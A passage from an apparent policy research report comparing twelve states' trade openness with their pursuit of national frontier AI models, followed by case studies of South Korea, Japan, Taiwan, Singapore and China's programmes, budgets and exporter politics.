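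By this measure, Switzerland may have used more computing power than some contestants in South Korea's race. SK Telecom did the main training of its A.X K1 model on 1,024 to 1,536 chips for about 73 days, or 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU hours. The Swiss figure may include experiments that the Korean one leaves out, and the training methods differed. But an observer could not tell from the hardware alone that South Korea is pursuing the frontier and Switzerland is hedging. They differ in their aims, since South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers, while the Swiss designed Apertus to be open to inspection and to work in many languages.

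Christoph argues that Apertus belongs in the research budget. He thinks spending on sovereignty should increase what a government can demand from others, and Switzerland can't withhold a model it has given away. For a similar amount, the government could have bought access to stronger commercial models.

This test leaves out the value of a domestic model as insurance against losing foreign suppliers. The canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Llama Scout, one of Meta's open models. Ticino would keep this service if every foreign supplier withdrew. Apertus was also cheap and is unlikely to provoke retaliation, so Swiss exporters probably have no strong objection to it.

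### Twelve states compared

The table below compares each country's trade with its step on the scale from reliance to pursuit. Our World in Data's *Trade as a share of GDP* (2026) defines trade as exports plus imports of goods and services, as a share of GDP. This share can exceed 100% because exports count at their full price, including imported parts, while GDP counts only the value added at home. The figures are the World Bank's for 2023, or 2022 for Japan, with those for Singapore, the Emirates and the Netherlands taken from the ranking *Trade openness*. The World Bank does not cover Taiwan, whose trade in goods alone exceeds its GDP.

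| State | Trade, % of GDP | Large domestic developer | Public money for models and compute | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 326 | No | Over 1 billion Singapore dollars across five years, pledged in 2024 | Hedging |
| United Arab Emirates | 202 | Yes, state-backed | $200 billion pledged for AI infrastructure | Pursuit |
| Netherlands | 166 | No | No comparable figure | Hedging |
| Switzerland | 138 | No | Over 10 million GPU hours for Apertus | Hedging |
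| Taiwan | Over 100 | No | No comparable figure | Hedging |
| Germany | 90 | No | €5 billion federal package | Hedging |
| South Korea | 88 | Yes | $75 billion announced in 2025 | Pursuit |
| France | 68 | Yes | $320 million in AI contracts, 2013–2024 | Pursuit |
| Japan | 47 | Yes | One of the two largest disclosed totals outside the US and China | Pursuit |
| India | 46 | Start-ups only | $1.25 billion | Hedging |
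| Russia | 42 | Yes | No comparable figure | Pursuit |
| China | 37 | Yes | Over $140 billion | Pursuit |

The figures for Germany, South Korea and the Emirates come from Chatham House's chapter on motives, and India's comes from its chapter on the building blocks of AI. The French figure comes from Stanford HAI, the Singaporean one from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and the Chinese one from *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The column mixes pledges with signed contracts, so it is not a sound basis for ranking the countries. In Germany, for example, Stanford HAI counts $505 million in signed AI contracts for 2013 to 2024, about a tenth of the federal package. The real gap between pledge and spending is smaller, because contracts leave out grants and other spending.

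Several of the labels in the last column are debatable. The United Arab Emirates funds the Falcon models and computing power on a scale few other countries attempt, but no Emirati model is close to the leading ones. Sberbank and Yandex train their own models in Russia, which the main American developers don't serve, but it is doubtful that either company aims at the frontier. India is labelled as hedging because its public programme concentrates on Indian languages, and the Netherlands because it funds GPT-NL, a Dutch-language model.

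### Whether openness goes with restraint

States whose trade exceeds their GDP appear at first to be less likely to pursue frontier AI. Of the five such states, only the United Arab Emirates does, compared with five of the other seven.

But those five are also the five smallest economies in the table. Each has a GDP below about $1.5 trillion, and the other seven are all above that, so dividing the countries by size gives the same two groups as dividing them by trade. Small countries generally trade more because they can't make as many of the things they need. The pattern doesn't hold within either group. The United Arab Emirates has the second-highest trade ratio of the five small economies and is the only one to pursue frontier AI. Among the seven large ones, Germany and South Korea have almost the same ratio but made different choices, and the same is true of India and Japan.

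Differences in country size could easily produce the pattern without any influence from exporters. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, which soon exhausts a small country's budget. Developers also need customers, and Chatham House notes that many middle powers lack the huge home markets of the United States and China. The apparent restraint of the Netherlands or Singapore may partly be a lack of means. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, advises the Netherlands to build on its own niches and presents Singapore as a model of what a country can do with limited resources.

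Wealth per person explains less than total size. Switzerland, Singapore and the Netherlands, among the richest countries in the table, all hedge, but so does India, the poorest.

Military threats don't explain the pattern well either. Taiwan is in more danger than France, yet France pursues frontier AI and Taiwan hedges. The threat of losing foreign technology better explains the choices of China and Russia. By the time they had to decide, the United States had already partly cut them off by restricting exports of advanced chips. Their firms had less foreign access left to protect, and the decision rule would predict pursuit.

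Of the factors in the table, having a large domestic developer most closely matches a state's strategy. All six pursuing states have one, and none of the six hedging states does. France and Germany are a useful comparison because both are rich EU members with large economies, but France has Mistral and Germany has no developer of similar standing. This pattern fits the idea that developers lobby for national programmes and that governments find it easier to support a firm that already exists.

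However, the match between the two columns is probably too close, because whether a country has a serious developer affects whether an observer classes its policy as pursuit. Governments also create developers, as the Emirates did. Chance also affects which countries have one. Google bought the British company DeepMind for about $500 million in 2014, and if DeepMind had stayed independent, Britain might now have a national champion to support.

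### Why so few states settle nothing

The evidence for a link between trade ratios and pursuit is weak. Randomly assigning the six "pursuit" labels to the twelve countries would give the five countries with the highest trade ratios at most one label between them about 12% of the time. Most researchers would not treat a pattern this likely to arise by chance as evidence of a link.

Relabelling one country can change whether the result is statistically significant. If the Emirates count as hedging, none of the five countries counts as pursuing, and the chance of a result this lopsided falls to under 3%, which many journals would accept as significant. If Russia counts as hedging instead, the chance rises to about 25%. Both changes are defensible, so a researcher could honestly get either result. A researcher could also move the dividing line at 100% of GDP after seeing the data.

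Adding countries would help only up to a point, because only a few dozen governments have a real choice about whether to build frontier AI. If 30% of open economies and 60% of closed ones pursued the frontier, a researcher would need about 42 countries of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Wang also considers a large statistical comparison infeasible and uses case studies instead.

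Case studies can also show what the table leaves out, such as whether exporters influenced the different choices of South Korea and Germany, which depend on trade almost equally.

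## Case studies of trade-dependent states: South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Singapore

Solingen's theory explains nuclear restraint best in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan. If exporters can also keep a government from building frontier AI, they should be able to do so in these countries. They are therefore a hard test of whether the theory extends to AI, because if their governments build frontier AI anyway, weak exporters cannot be the reason. Restraint would be weaker evidence for the theory, since a small economy or the lack of an AI industry could also explain it. Singapore depends on trade even more than the other three but has few AI developers, which makes it a useful comparison with South Korea.

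The records of these four countries show the order of events, who objected and what governments offered in return, which trade ratios leave out. But four cases cannot show how often trade-dependent states hold back from building frontier AI. All four governments depend on exporters, so there is no inward-looking coalition to compare them with. All four countries are also rich and need good relations with the United States, which could also explain their choices.

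### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's science ministry launched its sovereign AI model contest in 2025 with five teams. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026) reports that the ministry wanted a model with about 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. In January 2026 the ministry scored the teams on benchmarks (40 points), expert reviews (35) and users' opinions (25), and kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project* reports that Naver Cloud, once a favourite, lost its place because it had adapted foreign models instead of training one from scratch. The ministry could have accepted Naver's model if it had only wanted a good one for Korean companies, so independence from foreign developers evidently mattered in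 itself.

The ministry then offered a fourth place. The two eliminated teams, Naver and NC AI, declined to apply, as did the internet company Kakao. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) quotes an industry insider who thought many companies saw limited returns for the risk. The start-up Motif Technologies joined, but the ministry eliminated it in August despite strong results on international benchmarks, as Lee Gyu-lee reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

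By the autumn, officials had concluded that the contest was too small. Ryu Je-myung, a vice science minister, said that Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos in April had moved the global competition into a different phase. In October he announced a separate frontier project (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for a shareholding. About 3.9 trillion won should pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and the other 800 billion won for training data. The contest's two winners are due to get only 1,000 chips each in 2027. Ryu said the contestants, when consulted, had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would take something like the new project. They may well bid for the money, so their advice was not neutral.

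The ministry plans to choose a lead developer by open tender, possibly in February 2027, and to start in March, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. The contest will continue alongside this project, with more emphasis on models for particular industries.

Politicians and officials describe the goal differently. In November, President Lee Jae Myung promised parliament a sovereign model with the best performance in the world (World Journal, *South Korea Spends $3.5 Billion on a Sovereign AI Model*). A month earlier, Ryu had said in a question-and-answer session that competing on equal terms with America's richest companies was unrealistic, and he aimed for roughly the level of the best Chinese open models (Ahn 2026, *Ryu Je-myung: "The Foundation Model Project Will Continue"*). His goal is still close enough to the frontier to count as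 pursuing frontier AI.

South Korean developers may not be far from Ryu's target. In November LG released K-EXAONE 2.5, which scored 74.6 on a test of automating tasks, against 74.9 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. LG ran the test itself, and V4.1 Flash is not the strongest Chinese model. According to Sports Chosun's *Koo Kwang-mo stresses focus and prioritization* (2026), LG plans to finish a model with frontier-level performance by January 2027.

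South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The science ministry received 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and training people (*Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year*, The Korea Times, 2026). In September the ministry had asked for 3.85 trillion won for the chips and 800 billion won for the data (*Science Ministry to Put 9.4 Trillion Won into AI Next Year*, Seo, 2026). Parliament therefore appears to have left the frontier project's funding almost unchanged.

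Besides the project, the state supports the industry through the Public Growth Fund, which combines state and private money. By the end of November the fund had provided more than 8 trillion won in investment and other finance to AI-related companies. It plans to add over 10 trillion won in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026).

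### Exporters that also build models

In Solingen's theory, exporters and the industries that want state support are usually different companies with opposing interests. South Korea's large conglomerates include both. SK Group owns SK hynix, which exports memory chips, and SK Telecom, which is still in the model contest. LG sells appliances and chemicals worldwide and also owns LG AI Research, whose models it wants to use in power generation, chemicals and biotechnology. These conglomerates can settle bargains between exporters and AI developers internally, while similar bargains might take years of lobbying elsewhere.

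These exporters profit from the AI boom whichever country's models succeed, because every large model needs fast memory. According to The Free Press Journal's *Samsung, SK Hynix Pledge $519 Billion For Southwestern Chip Hub*, in June 2026 Samsung and SK hynix pledged 800 trillion won for a new chipmaking complex in South Korea's south-west; SK, GS Group and Naver pledged 550 trillion won for data centres. South Korea's president called the leaders of Samsung and SK hynix "national heroes", according to Jacobs's *South Korea is betting $880 billion*.

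The boom has also made the frontier project cheap for exporters. South Korea's exports reached $1 trillion in 2026, and the government's $3.5 billion stake in the project is about 0.35% of that. The government has also proposed 162.3 trillion won for a new Future Fund, roughly 35 times the cost of its stake, with most of the money coming from extra tax revenue from chipmakers. It can therefore support AI developers without raising anyone's taxes. Taxpayers still give something up, because the windfall could instead fund tax cuts or debt repayment, but few people notice that loss.

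SK's managers seem to think the danger of American retaliation is small. The planned chip complex will cost about 170 times as much as the government is putting into the frontier project, so SK would have a strong reason to keep SK Telecom out of the contest if it thought that building a Korean model might endanger its memory sales to American customers. It let SK Telecom compete. SK Telecom had already invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, so the group has an interest in Korean models, American models and the memory that both need.

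Samsung led none of the five original teams. If exporters feared the programme, Samsung would be a likely opponent, because it exports chips and had less to gain from the contest. But at the June event its chairman, Lee Jae-yong, discussed electricity, water, workers and incentives for a new plant. The government presented chips, data centres and AI for robots as one set of national projects and promised to spread the investment across the regions. This looks like logrolling, in which chipmakers get faster construction, model developers get computing power and regions outside Seoul get factories. Each therefore has a reason not to attack the others' share.

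Naver has become an exporter since losing the national contest. In November it signed a contract worth 2 trillion won to supply computing to an American company that runs AI models for customers. Its partners are Nvidia and the Canadian investor Brookfield, according to The Korea Times' *Naver clinches $1.5 bil. AI computing deal with US firm* (2026). The contract is worth more than two-fifths of the government's planned stake in the frontier project. Naver now has more to lose from a dispute with Washington than it did in January, and it no longer has a place in the contest to offset that risk.

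### Who objected in South Korea

The sharpest public criticism came from the opposition at a parliamentary hearing on 23 October. Park Jeong-ha of the conservative People Power Party said the frontier project would cost 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He feared it would give a few companies a monopoly and asked whether the government would press businesses to contribute. He also complained that the ministry had not shown parliament the document that started the project. Seo (2026) reports the exchange in *Bae Kyung-hoon: "Frontier AI Is Not the President's Order"*.

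Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, replied that officials had already changed the project to avoid favouritism. They had first considered giving the work to the contest's two winners. But raising support from about 1,000 chips per company to 10,000 or more would have looked like a gift to particular firms, so the ministry chose an open tender and a shareholding instead of a grant. The prospect of criticism changed who could apply for the project and what the state would receive, but not its goal.

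Academics questioned whether South Korea needed two programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University told Lee Gyu-lee that companies and public bodies would probably use the frontier model once it existed, leaving little reason to continue the contest. This was in effect an argument for more concentrated spending on frontier AI. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to define its goal, because the frontier will have moved by next year.

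Businesses had doubts about the terms. Yoo (2026) argued in an October newspaper column, *4.7 Trillion Won for Frontier AI, but Still No Blueprint*, that companies still could not tell what they would gain by taking part. If Park's figures are right, private investors must put in more than two won for every won from the state. A conglomerate can praise the project and still contribute little, so the tender in early 2027 will be better evidence of what conglomerates think of it than any statement made so far.

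The budget dispute was fiercer, but it was about the Future Fund. The People Power Party wanted to use the chipmakers' extra taxes to repay government debt. It settled for a tighter limit on how much ministers can change the fund's spending without parliament, which fell from 30% to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The fund passed by 156 votes to 95, and the budget by 181 to 34 with 36 abstentions. According to Pressian's *20 Minutes Before the Legal Deadline*, a small party objected to a deal made behind closed doors and a civic group wanted more welfare spending and fairer taxes, but neither complained that a national model would damage trade.

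All this opposition was fairly mild and concerned how to divide the money. The critics did not argue that South Korea should keep buying from American companies, and exporters did not lead the opposition. Their silence alone is weak evidence that they had nothing to fear.

### Washington's reasons to retaliate

The United States can put pressure on South Korea. In the trade deal the two governments set out in November 2025, Seoul accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its goods and promised not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on digital services. A Korean law that restricted foreign AI models could break that promise.

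Washington has little reason to object to the frontier project. About 83% of the state's money will go to Nvidia chips, so America's most valuable AI hardware supplier will be one of the main beneficiaries. Foreign companies can keep selling models to Korean customers, and South Korea also takes part in OpenAI's Stargate programme. The ministry has not decided whether to allow foreign investors into the project.

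A smaller programme, "AI for All", is more likely to cause trouble because it restricts foreign models. It will offer every resident free chatbots and AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are due to launch their services on 15 December (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Korea's 'AI for all' launches Dec. 15*). At least half of the models in each service must be Korean models that meet the government's standard for independence, and no more than 20% may be foreign (Seo, 2026, *Three Telecoms Firms and Kakao Enter "AI for All"*). An American company could call the 20% limit discrimination, but it applies only to services that the state subsidises, and the 2027 budget proposal gave them just 250 billion won, or about $190 million. Unlike a training cluster, the programme also gives voters something they can use directly.

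The frontier project predates the American suspension of June 2026. Park told the October hearing that the ministry had sent a first draft of the budget to the finance authorities on 29 May, two weeks before Washington acted. The ministry may have requested much less than 4.7 trillion won in that draft, so the suspension could still have increased the sum. But officials explained the project by citing the capabilities of Claude Mythos and the cyberattacks that such models make possible.

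South Korean exporters had faced a cutoff long before 2026. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking, and of two other chemicals. Christoph recounts that South Korean companies then found suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. That experience probably made a second source of AI seem sensible to them, although it also showed that a company can sometimes replace a foreign supplier without making the product at home.

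Restraint can fail in three ways, and South Korea best fits the one where exporters have little or no reason to object. Some exporters also stood to gain because they own the developers. There is little sign that exporters fought the programme and lost, or that a new threat changed their minds. A threat of tariffs in response to the 20% limit would test this reading. If it is right, Samsung and SK hynix would ask the government to relax the rule, and SK would have to choose between the interests of its chip business and those of its telecoms business.

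### Japan's exporters as investors

Japan gave up the option of building nuclear weapons under a government that had tied its political future to economic growth. In AI, by contrast, many of the companies that produce that growth are funding a national model.

Japan's main programme supports Noetra, a company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The trade ministry selected the company on 30 June 2026 and expects to provide up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.7 billion) over five years, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts the first year's share at 387.3 billion yen.

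Noetra's 44 investors include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa Electric, the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron and the component maker Murata, as well as Nippon Steel, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, according to Mynavi News' *44 Companies Including SoftBank and Sony Invest in Noetra* (2026). Like Sony and Honda, many of them are exporters that should object if the theory is right.

Noetra's backers support it largely because of the kind of model it plans to build. It plans to build a reasoning model first, then a model for text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028. By fiscal 2030 it aims for AI that understands space and other physical properties well enough to work in the real world, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Robot makers could put such a model into the machines they export, and it would also give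 them a fallback if foreign providers cut off access.

The earlier formula for exporters' net gain leaves this benefit out. If *b* is what exporters expect to earn from using the model in their own products, their gain becomes

g = q·e·L + b − p·R − t,

and they break even at a cutoff risk of (p·R + t − b) / (e·L). In the earlier example with invented figures, expected retaliation cost exporters $1.5 billion, tax cost them $0.5 billion and a full cutoff would have cost them $20 billion that a domestic model could save. They broke even at a risk of 10%. If the model also earns them $1 billion, they break even at 5%. If it earns them more than $2 billion, they gain from the project even when they expect no cutoff at all.

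The companies also describe a Japanese model as a form of insurance. NEC's president, Takayuki Morita, says it would give the country more options and so improve its economic security. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tanba, warns in Asia Times that relying on foreign models could send a company's confidential information abroad. The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer* reports that even large Japanese companies increasingly use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or China's Alibaba. It also reports growing concern about data leaving the country as AI handles more information about factories.

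Public statements at a launch are weak evidence of motives, especially from companies that hope for subsidies. Investment is better evidence, particularly when the stake is large. For a company like Hitachi, a small shareholding would be a cheap way to learn about the technology and stay on good terms with the trade ministry. The core members and other investors have also sent engineers to Noetra, which is a more convincing sign of commitment because good AI engineers are scarce.

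Japan's plan also began before the June suspension. The state agency that runs the support programme started accepting proposals in late March, according to The Nation Thailand's *SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda form new Japan-made AI venture*. The Decoder counted eight corporate investors when SoftBank's company was still a leading candidate for the money, and there were 44 by mid-July. Some later investors may have joined because of the suspension, but ordinary recruitment would produce the same increase.

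Japanese companies remain close to American providers. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and in February 2025 it agreed to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products across its group. Like SK, it supports a national model while owning part of a foreign competitor. Noetra will depend on Nvidia for about 27,500 Rubin chips, due to start operating in June 2028. IDC describes this as "a sovereignty built on dependence". The description is fair, but buying the project's most expensive component from an American company also makes American retaliation less likely, so Japanese exporters have little reason to worry about the project.

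Japan belongs on the pursuit step, though less clearly than South Korea. Noetra will have nearly three times as many chips as South Korea plans to buy for its frontier project, but it will get them later. The Decoder reports that Noetra is targeting about a trillion parameters by the end of the decade, while Kimi K3 already has 2.8 trillion. Noetra may never produce a general model near the frontier, but it aims to lead in AI for robots and other machines, where its investors know the market and own useful data.

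In Japan, as in South Korea, exporters did not hold back the national model project because they had little reason to object to it. Japan is the stronger case against applying the theory unchanged, since its exporters are among the project's owners. Concern about foreign suppliers may have moved some of them from indifference to support, but there is little sign that they had opposed a national model before.

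### Taiwan's small model and large chipmaker

Taiwan's best-known public model is the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, or TAIDE. The government launched it in 2023 with $7.4 million, according to *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024). Its developers adapted two generations of Meta's Llama models, using text from Taiwanese government bodies, media and businesses. South Korea's planned stake in its frontier project is more than 470 times TAIDE's launch funding. South Korea is clearly more ambitious, although the two sums come from different years and TAIDE is only part of Taiwan's spending.

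TAIDE's main political purpose is to protect Taiwan from China. Chinese law requires chatbots to follow "core socialist" values, and the Taiwanese government wanted an alternative that reflected the island's own culture and facts. The danger became clear in 2023, when a separate model released by Academia Sinica, the national academy, gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's National Day. Its training data probably included text from China.

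A small adapted model can do quite well at getting Taiwanese history right, and officials who need a chatbot for this don't need one that leads in programming or mathematics. The military threat to Taiwan therefore produced demand for a politically reliable model, which is much cheaper than a frontier one. But companies and ministries that distrust Chinese models would have fewer substitutes if they lost access to American ones. Insurance against that loss should be worth more to them than to users elsewhere, who could download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.

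Taiwan's exporters have concentrated on selling AI hardware. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, announced a model called FoxBrain in March 2025, but built it on Meta's Llama. Two months later, Nvidia said it would work with Foxconn and the Taiwanese government to build a supercomputer in Taiwan with 10,000 Blackwell chips. TSMC and Foxconn profit when American companies buy more chips and servers, and a Taiwanese rival to OpenAI would add little to their sales.

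TSMC may also give Taiwan some of the protection that other governments hope to get from a national model. Christoph cites Taiwan's position in advanced chipmaking as an example of bargaining power that others can't escape without unacceptable losses. If the American government cut Taiwan off from AI, it would endanger relations with the maker of almost all of America's best chips. If officials in Taipei count on this, they will see the risk of a cutoff as low and a frontier model as poor value.

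Bargaining power can't be the whole explanation, because South Korea has some too. American AI companies need memory chips from Samsung and SK hynix, but its government still decided to pursue frontier AI. South Korea also has several companies that wanted to build large models and could ask the government for help. Taiwan has world-class hardware companies but no comparable developer of large models.

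Taiwan is at the hedging step and has so far gone no further. The United States did not have to threaten it, as it did to stop Taiwan's nuclear work. There is little sign that exporters blocked a larger programme, and it is more likely that no powerful company demanded one.

### Singapore's regional languages

Singapore's main public model is SEA-LION, which the government launched in 2023 with a budget of about $52 million. Chavez reports that it covers 11 South-East Asian languages, including Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Its developers cited a strategic need for sovereign capabilities and a "West Coast American bias" in American models. They seem to have considered the risk of a cutoff too. The reasons that South Korean and Japanese officials give for building at the frontier were therefore familiar in Singapore, but its government chose a much smaller project.

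The first version of Singapore's SEA-LION model had between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the team trained it from scratch. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was far better overall, but SEA-LION was better at recognising the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages. The team built the second version on Llama and the third on Google's Gemma, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore moved away from training its own models as the free foreign ones improved, and it accepted both American and Chinese suppliers.

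Amazon's cloud provided the Nvidia chips for the early versions. The government has pledged over 1 billion Singapore dollars for AI over five years, but its strategy is to make the country a regional centre where foreign and local companies develop and sell AI. Open models help with this, since they can attract researchers, investors and partners from neighbouring countries. Requiring the use of a Singaporean model would undermine that strategy by making the country less attractive to foreign companies.

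Singapore is therefore hedging. The theory is most plausible here, because foreign investors and companies that trade across borders are central to the economy and the government has so far avoided measures that would hurt them. But Singapore could have chosen the same policy because it lacks the means to build frontier AI. South Korea's economy is more than three times the size of Singapore's, so a frontier project of the same cost would be more than three times as heavy a burden for Singapore. Few local firms would benefit from such a project, and it is unclear who would build it.

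### Why two build and two hedge

The table sets the programmes side by side. The budgets cover different periods, and the Taiwanese and Singaporean figures date from 2023.

| State | Main public programme | Builders | Step | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $3.5 billion planned for a frontier model, plus the contest | LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the contest | Pursuit | No: exporters had little reason to object |
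| Japan | Up to $6.7 billion over five years for Noetra | SoftBank, Sony, NEC, Honda and partners | Pursuit | No: exporters had little reason to object, and many expect to gain |
| Taiwan | $7.4 million for TAIDE | Publicly funded researchers | Hedging | Yes, but probably not because of exporters |
| Singapore | $52 million for SEA-LION | Publicly funded researchers | Hedging | Yes, perhaps partly because of exporters |

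Singapore and South Korea both depend on trade, so the difference in their AI industries better explains why they chose differently. When South Korea's government began its contest, several companies already had the engineers to train a large model. Those companies could use publicly provided chips immediately, and they later advised officials on the design of the next programme. Singapore's government had to create a team through its own research programme, and no large company lost a contract when that team switched to foreign base models.

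Japan complicates this account. Its companies had experience with models, but Noetra is new, and the prospect of 1 trillion yen helped create it. A government can apparently assemble a national developer if enough rich companies want one. Japan had SoftBank, with money and data centres, and dozens of manufacturers that expected to use the result. Taiwan has rich companies too, but their best opportunity is supplying AI developers elsewhere. The type of goods a country exports may therefore matter more than the amount, because robot makers want a model they can build into their machines, while contract chipmakers mainly want customers.

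Economic size remains a serious alternative explanation, as it was for the twelve states compared earlier. Japan and South Korea have the largest economies of the four and are the two that pursue frontier AI. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of size from that of the AI industry. Taiwan comes closest to providing a test, because its chip revenues could pay for a much larger project than TAIDE, but its recent programmes are also the hardest to compare with those of the other three.

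The nuclear cases differ from all four AI cases because they involved American threats. Washington made no threat over South Korea's frontier project like the one Park faced in 1975, and Nvidia is selling both South Korea and Japan the chips for their projects. The two countries show that dependence on trade doesn't hold a government back by itself, but it is unclear from their cases what Samsung, Honda or their governments would do if building a national model put the companies' American sales at risk.

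## Case studies of closed and mixed economies: China, Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates

South Korean and Japanese companies could back a national model and still buy American chips, but China's government has repeatedly stopped Chinese companies from buying foreign chips they wanted. It shuts out foreign AI services while pursuing frontier AI at home. Because China is also one of the world's largest exporters, it is the hardest country to reconcile with a simple version of Solingen's theory.

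Russia shares China's wish for independence but has far fewer chips. India combines a nationalist government with an outsourcing industry that depends on foreign clients. The United Arab Emirates trades more than most countries relative to its GDP, but its rulers hardly need exporters' support.

### China's plans for self-reliance

China's leaders wanted to depend less on foreign technology long before Washington restricted AI chips. In January 2006 they began a 15-year science plan that aimed to limit dependence on imported technology to 30% and to raise research spending from 1.34% of GDP to 2.5% by 2020. *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006) describes a long argument over the plan. Some Chinese economists thought multinational companies were the cheapest source of better technology and wanted the country to concentrate on remaining the world's leading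 manufacturing base. Most scientists and engineers replied that these companies no longer handed over their advanced technology, and that China had given up some of its leverage over them when it joined the World Trade Organization.

The economists' advice would have suited an outward-looking coalition, but they lost the dispute. Exporters had mixed interests in it, since the royalties that Chinese manufacturers paid for foreign technology cut into already thin profits. Critics accused the science ministry of championing large national programmes partly to increase its own budget. The planners took inspiration from a 1956–67 plan that had helped China build nuclear weapons and satellites, the kind of state programme Solingen associates with inward-looking coalitions.

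Foreign pressure already played a part in 2006. Cao and colleagues point out that American restrictions on technology with military uses made foreign suppliers look unreliable.

In *Made in China 2025* (2015), China's State Council complained that the country still depended heavily on foreigners for key technologies. The plan and its roadmap set targets for Chinese firms' share of the home market between 2025 and 2030, including 80% for high-performance computers and 70% for industrial robots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026). The same report describes how China repeatedly attracts foreign companies while it needs their technology, then restricts their access to the market once domestic products are good enough.

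This policy brought the kind of retaliation that Solingen's theory depends on. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on most imports from China after finding that Chinese technology policies harmed American companies. The tariffs hurt Chinese exporters, while the policy mainly benefited other firms. If exporters had been able to restrain the government, it should have retreated, but later plans extended the same goals.

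One reason may be that the policy had itself created exporters. China now leads the world in solar panels and electric vehicles, two industries that grew with state support and in a protected home market. These companies need foreign customers, as Park's supporters did in South Korea, but they also owe part of their success to industrial policy, so high exports don't show that a country's exporters want the state to do less.

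### The winners from closed markets

Chinese chip designers gain most directly when Beijing keeps foreign chips out. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, and took 28% of the market, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia's share fell to 34%. These figures overstate how close Huawei is to Nvidia because they count chips, and each Huawei chip is less powerful. Smaller designers have gained access to investors. The stock exchange review of Moore Threads took only 88 days, and the company began trading in December 2025, according to Luan, who writes for the research firm Tech Buzz China. Its rival MetaX began trading less than two weeks later.

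Government guidance funds often take a stake or a board seat in the companies they finance, so a rule that favours domestic chips can also raise the value of the state's own investments. Banks also lend to technology firms. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, puts loans to small and medium-sized technology firms at 3.63 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) by the end of 2025. Some large banks were aiming to lend innovative companies about 30% more.

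Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which run China's largest internet platforms, gain from the closed market for models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to satisfy the internet regulator on security and content, and no leading American chatbot has permission. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't serve customers in China, so both sides keep the market closed. Chinese developers can therefore compete for more than a billion potential users without facing the strongest foreign products. But the three companies also need large numbers of chips, so they have good reason to oppose restrictions on Nvidia.

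The military's interests are also divided, since a military laboratory can support self-reliance as a national policy and still prefer American chips for its own work. Industrial plans reflect priorities that civilian and military officials develop together, and domestic suppliers can't cut off the armed forces on a foreign government's orders. But organisations linked to the military have tried to buy Nvidia's H200 chip on the grey market, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025), which cites a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers.

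### The companies that wanted Nvidia's chips

Chinese companies rarely criticise government policy in public, but their orders show that they wanted Nvidia's chips. In September 2025 the internet regulator told Alibaba and others to cancel orders for a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Several had expected to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?* reports that regulators had concluded that domestic chips were at least as good as the weakened products Nvidia could legally sell in China.

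Officials then told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed, as Thubron reported in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. It was unclear whether the order covered the whole country, but it could affect much of the industry because most Chinese data centres have received some public money.

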